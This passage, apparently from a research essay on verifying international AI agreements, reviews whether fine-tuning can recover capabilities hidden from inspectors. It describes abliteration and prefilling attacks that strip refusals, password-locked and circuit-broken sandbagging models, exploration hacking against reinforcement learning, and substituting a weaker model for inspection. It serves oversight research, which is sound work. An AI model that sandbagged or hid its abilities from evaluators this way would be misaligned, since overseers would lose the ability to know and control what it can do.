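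This helps explain a discrepancy that Hossain and colleagues cite from an earlier review. Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers found that the best defence lasted only several hundred. A developer's own test is therefore weak evidence that an inspector would fail to break the defence.

Some defences fail even when the attacker does no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two simple methods on TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make a model deteriorate under harmful training. One method, abliteration, finds a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. The other, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue.

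Prefilling had only a modest effect on the 8-billion-weight models, but abliteration was often enough by itself. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the share that SEAM answered from 2% to 73%, and TAR's share from 5% to 26%. On another set, SEAM went from 0% to 96% and TAR from 4% to 62%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack succeeded, which somewhat overstates the attack's success. However, choosing ten versions in advance still gave about 85% of the full success rate on average.

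Kuo and colleagues conclude that these defences only discourage a model from using the harmful knowledge it learned in its original training and do not remove that knowledge. Their measurements support the claim about discouragement better than the claim that the knowledge remains, because the judge assessed whether answers were harmful but not whether they were correct. Abliteration lowered SEAM's score on a general knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so it seems to remove refusals without destroying much else, which indirectly supports the claim that the knowledge remains.

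*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three other models, one of which had safety built into its initial training. Harmful responses increased substantially when the researchers either combined malicious instructions with prefilling or suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal.

For an inspector, such methods have an advantage over fine-tuning on answers. Abliteration needs example requests but no answers to them, so it cannot teach the model the forbidden subject, and any correct answer the model then gives must draw on something it already had. Abliteration would be a sensible first step with a model that openly refuses. There is much less reason to expect it to work on a model that gives wrong answers because of unlearning, since refusal is not the obstacle there.

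### Fifteen defences and their limits

Zloczower and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the failures so far than separate mistakes that more careful developers might avoid. They sorted the fifteen defences in their survey by what the designer wants to happen during an attack. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the attack proceed but is meant to make the model useless in the process.

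The fifteen defences can also be classified by what the developer trains for. Fourteen follow one of four mathematical templates, and the other combines two.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Where the protection may end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Safe behaviour that survives small changes to the model | Outside the range of changes used in training | Vaccine |
| Information removal | Internal activity on harmful inputs that carries no useful information | When further training builds new internal patterns | RepNoise |
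| Look-ahead | A safe or useless model after a simulated attack | Beyond the length of the simulated attack | TAR |
| Coupling | A link between learning harmful behaviour and losing general ability | When training breaks the link | SEAM |

The robust-region template shows the problem most clearly. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

max over δ in Δ of L(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ).

L is low when the model is both safe and useful, and L_c is low when it performs well on ordinary tasks. The change δ can affect the weights or the internal activity, and Δ is the set of changes the developer plans for. Because the formula takes the maximum over Δ, the developer has to prepare for the worst change in that set. But the formula places no requirement on the model outside Δ, and an attacker who trains for long enough can move the weights beyond it. Look-ahead defences have a similar limit, because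 the developer has to choose how many steps to simulate.

Zloczower and colleagues tested this explanation with six of the fifteen defences, covering every template except information removal. They applied each defence to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked the defended models at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Every attack used LoRA and made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, which took 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each attack.

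Harmfulness rose in every run, by between 0.022 and 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.372. The defences failed most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate. After three passes through the data, the six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

In other runs, harmfulness rose while general ability fell. Qwen3-8B, protected by a defence called VAA, reached a peak harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest learning rate, then fell to 0.241. Over the same run, its accuracy on general questions dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A misuser would have gained little from that model. An inspector would also have reason to distrust a low score from it, because the attack might have destroyed the ability it was meant to reveal.

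These experiments provide little direct evidence about recovering knowledge, because they tested ability only with general questions that had no dangerous content. One of the six defences was originally a method for unlearning hazardous biology, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers. Their theory about the limits of defences might apply equally well to hidden knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but the 72 runs did not test it.

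VAA on a model called Zephyr-7B was the one clear exception to the general pattern. The model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. The defence made the model less accurate on general questions, with a starting accuracy of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Accuracy fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest rate, though the model still worked to some extent.

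Zloczower and colleagues point out that their attack had a finite budget, so they cannot tell whether VAA would have withstood longer training on Zephyr. They also used a single random seed for each run and one type of training data. Qi and colleagues had broken TAR and RepNoise by varying such details, and the same might work here. An inspector who reached the end of the allotted training time with this model could not tell whether the low score meant that the defence was durable, that it was about to fail, or that the model had no hidden capability.

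## The second view: breaking public safeguards says little about a state that hides abilities

All the safeguards that researchers broke in these experiments came from developers who published their methods and wanted other people to use their models. A state that hid an ability from inspectors would have different aims, more money and no reason to explain what it had done. Supporters of the second view therefore accept the results but doubt that they show how often inspectors would recover a hidden ability.

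### What a cheating state needs from a lock

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists four conditions for a good public defence. A cheating state could relax most of them.

| Condition | Developer who releases the weights | State that faces an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance: harmful training fails or costs too much | Against anyone, for as long as copies circulate | Against one team, until the inspection ends |
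| Stability: the model stays good at harmless tasks | Essential | Only after the state has unlocked the model |
| Generalization: the defence holds against unfamiliar training data | Across many kinds of harm | Only for the limited skill |
| Trainability: users can still fine-tune for harmless purposes | Optional but valuable | Unnecessary, though its absence might look suspicious |

Making a model more resistant to tampering usually makes it less useful. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave tamper resistance four times as much weight in training an early version of TAR, the average biology score after an attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but the model's score on other subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%. They also wanted users to be able to adapt the protected model, and checked that it could still learn economics. A cheating state could ignore both usefulness and adaptability and make the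 model much more resistant, as long as it could restore the model afterwards.

Supporters of the first view reply that if the owner can easily restore an ability, fine-tuning must be able to recover it from the weights. This is a good reply when a state plans to repair a damaged model by training it, because the inspector has the same weights and can attempt the same repair, unless the repair depends on data that only the owner has.

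The reply is much weaker against a secret trigger, because a lock that its owner can open instantly may still be hard for others to bypass. Fine-tuning gets around the usual laboratory locks by weakening a simple rule, but a state could look for a lock without that weakness, perhaps using cryptography.

### Secrecy and money

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also recommends that developers disclose when their defences fail and test them against attackers who know the method. Researchers who break public defences benefit from this openness. Qi and colleagues, for example, worked from released models, code and training data, but a cheating state would publish none of these.

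Secrecy would probably have slowed these attackers more than it stopped them. Che and colleagues chose their attacks for variety and prominence, not to suit a particular defence, and still recovered at least 70% of the score lost to seven of eight unlearning methods. The exception was TAR, which Qi and colleagues beat consistently by using their knowledge of how it worked, though reshuffling the data had sometimes been enough. These results don't show how well attacks would work against a kind of lock that nobody has published.

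A state could also spend far more on its defence. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight AI chips. The model held out for longer when they simulated longer attacks during training, but they settled on 64 steps, partly to save computing time. They also repaired a specific weakness. One attack, which trained the model on harmless text before the hazardous text, had raised the biology score to 58.7%. After they added a short version of that attack to TAR's training, the full attack reached only 29.7%. A state could repeat this cycle for months with thousands of chips, rehearsing every published method that inspectors might use.

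The inspector could also spend more, and would still act after the state had built its defence. But nobody has published a test of a defence built on that scale, so the existing experiments don't show which side would gain more from a larger budget.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

The researchers who broke public safeguards knew which subject the developer had suppressed and how well the original model had performed on it. Che and colleagues could therefore tell that their best attack on TAR had recovered only 19% of the loss, because it raised the score from 0.28 to 0.36 and the original score was 0.70. An inspector would see the first two scores but wouldn't know the original. If the original had been 0.36, the same attack would have recovered everything. The inspector couldn't tell whether the model was weak, the attack had failed, or the attack had damaged the model.

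Taylor and colleagues had to design their auditing game around this problem. They did not let the honest models lose more than five percentage points on any test in the game, because they knew of no reliable way to tell whether a model that had become worse had lost an ability or learned to hide it.

An inspector could try to estimate the missing score from the model's size or its skill at related tasks. A model that was excellent at most kinds of hacking but hopeless against power grids would look suspicious. The state could avoid this by training its model to imitate a weaker one on all tasks. Size can also mislead. In the auditing game, the organisers padded one small, honest model with layers that did nothing, and the testers were 95% confident that it was sandbagging.

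More effort does not remove the ambiguity, because it is not obvious when an inspector has tried hard enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some way left to improve a model's score. The UK AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A team that has succeeded with other models might therefore fail with the submitted one for reasons unrelated to deception.

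### Calibrating an inspection on planted abilities

The first view's best answer to the ambiguity is that inspectors could measure their success rate in advance. One team would hide abilities in practice models, and another would try to bring them out without knowing the triggers. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this kind of test, since the first team can use the password to check the second team's results.

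If the second team recovers all n of the n planted abilities, it can be 95% confident that its recovery rate for locks of that kind is at least 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of only 74%. The team would need 59 successes without a failure to raise that bound to 95%, and 299 to raise it to 99%. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across their two games and one team of testers, and they say they cannot offer statistical guarantees.

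The calculation also assumes that the state's lock is like a random draw from the practice locks. A cheating state would instead choose the lock it thought inspectors were most likely to miss. Suppose the testers practise equally on ten designs, recovering every ability behind nine of them but only 40% of those behind the tenth. They recover 94% on average, but would recover only 40% against a state that chose the tenth design. The rate could be even lower against a design they have never seen.

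There is some reason to expect success against known locks to carry over to unfamiliar ones. If training works by weakening a simple rule that makes the model do badly, the details of the rule should not matter much. Redwood Research argues that success against a few very different practice models would support this explanation. It worries, however, that practice models underperform only because someone designed them to, while a scheming model might underperform through a different mechanism. That difference matters less in an inspection, where the main suspicion is that the state designed its model to underperform.

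A harder problem is that testers can only practise on abilities they can already observe. An inspecting state that complies with the agreement has no model above the limit, so it would have to practise on a permitted skill it had planted, such as breaking into ordinary office software. It would then have to assume that the forbidden skill would be equally easy to recover.

Calibration is therefore a partial answer. It can expose an incompetent inspection. Inspectors can also lock a harmless ability in a copy of the submitted model to check that fine-tuning works on that model at all. But calibration cannot measure their chance of defeating a lock that nobody on their side has thought of.

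### Four conditions, applied to a power grid

Redwood Research's essay covers the conditions under which elicitation puts a reliable upper bound on what a model will do. These conditions are easier to assess with a specific task. Suppose an agreement limits attacks on power grids, and inspectors test a model on 100 simulated substations. In each one, the model has to get from an office network to the control system and open a circuit breaker. The state is in breach if its model can succeed at more than 50.

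**The training examples must resemble the test.** Suppose the substations use equipment from ten manufacturers, and inspectors train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model hides its skill against only one manufacturer's equipment, the training has an even chance of missing it. Redwood Research gives a similar example, in which a developer splits ten dangerous tasks in half and the model sandbags on just one. The inspectors can solve this by including substations with each manufacturer's equipment in both sets, if they can build realistic copies.

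Training can also differ from the test in a less obvious way, because a model training on demonstrations predicts text that someone else wrote, while during the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the difference could imitate the demonstrations well and still fail when writing its own commands. The essay suggests inserting human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own attempts, so that the model can't predict which kind of text comes next.

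**The training signal must penalize underperformance.** A simulated substation works well because the breaker either opens or stays closed. If inspectors asked for written attack plans instead, graders might not recognize a good one, and training would then reward plans that impressed them, whether or not the plans would work.

Redwood Research suggests a way to handle a model that never tries an approach that would work. One trained model would propose strategies, and another would check that the tested model carries them out competently. A person would step in when the results looked suspiciously poor.

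Training may also miss rare underperformance, because a few deliberate failures barely affect the average error. This would hardly matter if the agreement set a limit of 50 successes out of 100, unless the model was close to that limit. It would matter a great deal if the agreement prohibited any model that could attack even one substation.

**The demonstrations must be as good as the model's best strategy.** A human expert might plan one careful intrusion, while the model might do better by trying thousands of variations. Training the model to copy the expert could then teach it a worse method than the one it was hiding. Redwood Research mentions that on one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the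 people demonstrating the task.

A compliant inspecting state would have no stronger model to use as the demonstrator, so it would have to rely on reinforcement learning. That would be a reasonable solution for substations but a poor one for a skill that inspectors cannot score automatically, such as designing a pathogen.

**The tools and training methods must stay the same.** Suppose the model opens only 35 breakers in March, even after inspectors fine-tune it. By September, the state has written better software for running it, and the same weights open 60. The March result was accurate for the methods the inspectors used, but it no longer shows the most the state can do with the model. This is a realistic concern. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

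Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. A developer can do this because it controls the servers and knows which tools it has added. But inspectors would need the right to return, and they might never see the state's private tools. A safety margin would help, but they would have to guess its size.

Inspectors would also face stronger opponents than a developer does when it tests its own model for misuse. A developer that wants to know what lone terrorists could do with its model can hire a team that is larger and more skilled than they are, and the essay imagines one with 100 full-time contractors. Inspectors would have to match the engineers who built the model. On the power-grid task, they could largely meet the requirements for training examples and scoring by designing the test carefully, but they would have much less control over whether their methods kept pace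 with the owner's.

### Submitting a weaker model

Instead of training a model to resist fine-tuning, a state could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. A finding of no hidden abilities would then be correct for the submitted model, but it wouldn't apply to the one the state uses.

The state might not need to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 800 million weights with small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module but updated the shared weights only some of the time. Removing a module took away much of what the model had learned about that subject, and switching the module back on restored it. Without the module, the model resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as a model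 that had never been trained on the relevant data.

The researchers designed the method so that developers could offer sensitive abilities only to trusted users. A state could use it to submit a model without the cybersecurity module and keep the module at home. It is unclear how well this would work at full scale. The largest model Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion weights, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a cyberattack. Their fine-tuning also used only about 500,000 tokens, or word fragments. They expect a much larger fine-tuning attack would partly restore the ability, even in a model that had never been trained on the relevant data.

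*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to do something similar with an existing model. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the owner can remove. When one or more of the method's components were missing, the model still scored between 65.9% and 70.2% on WMDP after those experts were removed. An inspector would therefore have plenty of hazardous knowledge to find if the owner had done the job badly.

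Supporters of the first view reply that a model's identity needs a separate check. They are right, because any test of a submitted model would have the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check based on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the weights. Secure hardware would record a model's hash during testing and again during use, and inspectors would compare the two. They could also re-run parts of the declared training to confirm where the weights came from. The agreement would have to treat any add-on module as part of the model.

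This check is not ready to use. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it was one to four years away and left open whether existing chips could withstand tampering by a state. Comparing the models' answers is a weaker alternative. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the commercial version of the problem, in which a company advertises one model and secretly runs another. A company might do this for only some requests. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), when other tests allowed for the normal variation among honest companies, 200 requests were not enough to detect a company that swapped the model for 10% of requests.

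Both kinds of check also require access to the model the state actually uses. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public models would not reveal large secret deployments, including those for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies might notice the economic or military effects of a powerful secret model, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that cyber operations would be among the hardest uses to detect. A secret model for attacking power grids would fall into this category.

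A cheating state would hide the ability or substitute another model, whichever was less likely to be detected. If fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability with probability r, and the identity check catches a substitution with probability d, the state's risk of detection is the smaller of the two. With r at 95% and d at 30%, the risk is 30%. That would still deter a state that stood to gain 1 and lose 4, whose threshold was 20%. It would not deter a state that valued the secret model at 20, whose threshold was 83%. Better fine-tuning would not change this unless the identity check also improved.

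## What happened when evaluators fine-tuned models built to hide their abilities

Inspectors can use an identity check to confirm that they have the right model, but they must still find out what it can do. Several research teams have practiced this by hiding a model's ability behind a trigger and then testing which methods bring it out without the trigger. Such a model is more like what a cheating state might submit than a public model with safeguards is, because its makers want it to look weaker than it is.

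### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion weights on four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. On the first three tasks, which call for long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a correct option contains much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize.

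When the demonstrations came from an older, weaker model, Llama-7B, fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability. The locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 in a similar way, fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to measure its weapons-related and hacking abilities. The Llama-7B result makes a low score on that kind of test less reassuring.

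The demonstrations did not have to cover everything the model was hiding. In one experiment, each locked subject had its own password, and training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others. Training on a subject that was not locked had little effect. An inspector might therefore succeed with examples of only part of a hidden skill, but the examples would have to include some of it.

A state controls its model's training from the beginning, so it might be able to build a lock that is harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with tiny models on an artificial problem. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small. They also say they did not try to represent a developer who sets out to defeat an auditor and adds protection against fine-tuning. Their success in unlocking models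 therefore supports the first view mainly for a state that puts little effort into its lock.

### Harder locks and conflicting results

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested password-locked models and circuit-broken models, which add a second layer of concealment intended to make them harder to unlock. According to Le and colleagues, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning for this reason.

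Later studies disagree about which way of hiding abilities better resists fine-tuning. Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven password-locked models and recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. Recovery can exceed 100% because training sometimes raises a model slightly above its unlocked score. When they fine-tuned a circuit-broken model that they had built themselves, they recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since the password restored almost all of it.

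Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, using the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. After full-parameter fine-tuning, the two circuit-broken models scored 58% and 29%, while their password-locked counterparts scored 28% and 18%.

The low scores on the password-locked models probably have more to do with the attack than with the lock. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. This doesn't explain why circuit-breaking worked in one study and failed in the other, but the scoring method might. When Le and colleagues applied their own method to the released circuit-broken model, it appeared to recover 89% of the gap when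 they scored only which option the model chose, but 35% when they required a coherent written answer. A model can therefore do well on multiple-choice questions while still being unable to use the ability properly.

If Le and colleagues' lower figure is typical of circuit-breaking, an inspection that relies on fine-tuning could pass a model that is over the limit. A model that scores 25 out of 100 when locked and 90 when unlocked would rise only to about 37 if fine-tuning recovered 19% of the gap, so it would pass under a limit of 50.

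Fine-tuning was not always the best method. On one of the released password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues reached 57% just by supplying the opening words of an answer, compared with 39% for the better of two standard kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on few examples was also erratic. In a separate experiment, they instructed a model with 32 billion weights to underperform and then fine-tuned it five times. Its scores on a school science test averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so an inspector who trained it only once could easily have got a very low score.

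Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model that was also meant to withstand fine-tuning. It kept withholding software flaws after small amounts of training but stopped doing so after larger amounts.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the results of an auditing game that was closer to a real inspection. Taylor and colleagues set up a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. The blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, it had to present clear evidence, be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and be no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

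The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, came from the same Llama model with 70 billion weights. Cedar underperformed on many of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. The red team also gave two of the three honest models odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third honest model, Yew, was the small one padded with layers that did nothing. The rules barred the blue team from working out which original models the five models were based on, so it could not look up how well they ought to perform.

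In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts, and it classified only Oak correctly. Some prompts raised honest models' scores more than Cedar's, and the team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for release. Probes, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar but also some honest models, and the team gave them little weight.

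In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations. It used just one at a time, expecting that an honest model would learn little from it. For each test, the team trained the suspect model many times over on a transcript of a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, solving a problem, and kept the version that scored highest. This time the team classified two models correctly.

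| Model | Where it was sandbagging | Confidence that it was sandbagging, before training | Confidence after training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Many tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | Nowhere | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Baobab | Nowhere | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | Nowhere | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The rules rewarded confident answers, so these percentages probably overstate how sure the team was, but the changes in them are still informative. Training exposed Cedar after 160 hours of questioning had failed to, but it also led the team to drop a correct suspicion about Oak.

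The team had trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems and seen no improvement on the hacking exercises. It ran out of time before training any model on a hacking demonstration. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score on those exercises rose by 35 percentage points. The team had treated the earlier lack of improvement as evidence that Oak was honest, but it was very weak evidence because that training had almost no chance of recovering the hidden ability.

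The same kind of training did work on Cedar. Training on a single demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's scores by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Training on one task could improve its performance on others because Cedar was holding back on so many. A model that hid only its skill at attacking power grids would be more like Oak.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help recover either sandbagger's hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores generally fell too. Other researchers had succeeded with this method on locked models, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that those researchers' training data may have been closer to the tests.

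### Why the method worked as elicitation but not as detection

The blue team had found a method that could unlock both sandbagging models, but it still lost, partly because it was short of time. The game included 21 combinations of model and test, which left fewer than four person-hours for each in the second phase, and the team never trained Yew. An inspection that checked one model against a limit on one skill would be much less hurried.

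More time would not have prevented every false accusation, because some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions after one demonstration. The small model that the blue team knew to be honest also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after one demonstration, and it gained just as much when the demonstration came from a programming test. Training brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the game in the demonstration.

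A capability limit depends only on the final score, and the method did well on that measure. On every test where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, training on one demonstration of that test raised the model's score at least as high as its trigger did. So if the trained score had stayed below an agreed limit, the score the owner could unlock with the trigger would have been below it too.

Oak shows how different these two uses of the same result can be. Its trigger raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. If a similar model scored 30 out of 100 when inspectors first tested it, its owner could reach 43 with the trigger, and the inspectors could reach 65 by fine-tuning. With a limit of 70, the inspectors could correctly report that they had found no breach, since their score of 65 would more than account for the trigger. But if they accused the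 state of hiding 35 points of ability, they would overstate the effect of the lock almost threefold.

A limit of 50 would be harder to apply, because the model would exceed it only after fine-tuning. One demonstration seems unlikely to teach a model how to hack, and the owner could train on it as easily as the inspectors could, so inspectors could reasonably count the higher score. They could not reasonably count the tic-tac-toe result, because that demonstration supplied the answer. Inspectors could avoid this problem by testing the model on substations whose solutions differ from those in the training examples.

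These results favour the first view, as long as the inspector has a demonstration of the right task.

### Scoring answers instead of supplying them

An inspector without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning instead, but two studies suggest that it unlocks models less reliably. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it usually recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faulty code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated one that could solve almost none of the problems, because there were so few correct attempts to reward.

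Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied models that avoid good attempts by design. In *Exploration Hacking*, they trained models to underperform on programming and biology tasks and then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning. Their method had the model make several attempts at each problem and compared each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, its influence on the training is

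Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive value makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training moves the model towards the successful approach. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that tried a good approach only once in 10,000 attempts would probably succeed no more than once or twice in 1,000 groups of eight.

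The more strongly locked programming model normally passed about 65% of the tests, but only about 20% when the trigger for underperforming was present, and reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. More weakly locked versions did recover. In a biology experiment, the locked model got better at answering questions without the trigger but worse at answering those with it, even though the training rewarded correct answers. An inspector who checked the fine-tuning on ordinary questions would have seen it working and might have trusted the low score on the dangerous ones.

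Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example solutions, succeeded on the same models. On the biology task, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after 10 training steps. The weakly locked programming models returned to their normal level after about 80 steps, and the strongly locked ones after about 100. It makes sense that supervised fine-tuning succeeded, because the examples contain the approach that the model has been avoiding, so the model doesn't have to find that approach itself and can't keep it out of the training data.

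The models in this study were also easy to detect. They reasoned openly about underperforming, and an outside language model could usually distinguish them from weaker models that weren't hiding anything, even when it was given only their final answers. A state preparing for an inspection would try to avoid both weaknesses, so inspectors should not count on finding either.

### Where the inspector's demonstrations would come from

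Supervised fine-tuning helps an inspector only if the inspector has good examples to train on. Researchers have had plenty from stronger models. Greenblatt and colleagues could use GPT-4 to show a 7-billion-weight model how to program, and the blue team could use Claude Opus. A compliant inspecting state may not have a stronger model to supply examples. Jang and colleagues also caution that full example solutions may be unavailable in the situations that worry them most, and they describe their own success with supervised fine-tuning as a basic check.

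However, the model that provides the examples does not always have to be stronger than the model being tested. For the programming task, Jang and colleagues took examples from a model with 4 billion weights, kept the good ones, and used them to unlock a model with 14 billion. A weaker model's examples can apparently be enough if someone can pick out the good ones.

This could help when the limit is well above zero. If the agreement allows models that open 50 circuit breakers out of 100, the inspecting state can legally own a model that opens 49 and use those 49 solutions as demonstrations, which would probably come from the easier substations. Greenblatt and colleagues give some reason to think these would be enough, since they found that training on mathematics problems of one difficulty level also unlocked the other levels. They also found that training on mediocre demonstrations before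 using reinforcement learning often worked faster than reinforcement learning alone. An inspector could do the same with simulated substations.

A ban on any ability at all would make this much harder, because no permitted model could supply even one successful demonstration, so human experts would have to write them. The approach also depends on recognizing a good answer, and nearly all of these experiments used tasks where that was easy, such as exam questions with an answer key or programs that pass or fail a test. Taylor and colleagues say they did not test open-ended work, where it may be impossible to produce an ideal demonstration.

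### How much two successes are worth

These studies tested too few models to give a precise recovery rate. By the formula for planted abilities, the auditing game's two successes out of two give 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 22%. Le and colleagues' eleven successes with password-locked models give a lower bound of 76%, if the models count as independent trials. They may not be independent, because all eleven had the same kind of lock, and the same researchers' circuit-broken model resisted fine-tuning.

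Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons, such as a model that decides for itself to sandbag and adapts when someone tries to stop it.

Even the lowest of these rates would be just above the 20% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example with modest stakes. But eleven successes out of eleven are too few to show that inspectors could reach the 83% needed when a secret model offers a decisive military advantage.

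## The third view: better defences will end the advantage

Every recovery rate so far comes from an attack on an existing safeguard or lock. Supporters of the third view expect later ones to be much harder to break, and they have good reason to call the field young. Twelve of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed date from 2025 or later, and researchers have mostly tested such defences on small models.

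Developers also add most of these defences after the model has learned the dangerous material, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be part of the reason they fail. Tests of the defences are improving too. *TamperTest*, for example, tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout an attack, whereas older tests usually measured them only before and after. Developers who can see how a defence weakens during an attack have a better chance of fixing it before release.

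### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that had never learned the biology most useful for making weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched all their training data for those terms. In the full version of the filter, any document with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, a small model that decided whether to discard it. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded all such documents, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

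They attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. They report that the models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit-breaking in the comparison models but brought back nothing in the filtered ones.

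O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, and mention that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. An expense like that might stop a lone misuser but not a state.

Rosati and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they included the strongly filtered model in their comparison of defences. The model started at 40.8% on the WMDP biology questions and, at the highest learning rate, passed 60% after an average of about 126 steps. All nine methods applied after training failed sooner at that rate. At a third of the rate, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while the other nine methods passed 60% within an average of 70 steps.

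The two tests are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original test. Some of the rise to 60% may come from learning shortcuts like this. Rosati and colleagues also did not compare the model with an unfiltered version of itself, so their results do not show how much of its resistance came from the filter.

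A later paper made that comparison. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* after changing how each one stored its weights. A language model decides which earlier words to attend to by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If q is a query and k is a key, then

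(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

for any positive number α. Someone can therefore scale up the weights that produce the queries and scale down those that produce the keys without changing any of the model's answers. But the change does affect how quickly the model learns, because a training step of a given size now has a different effect on each set.

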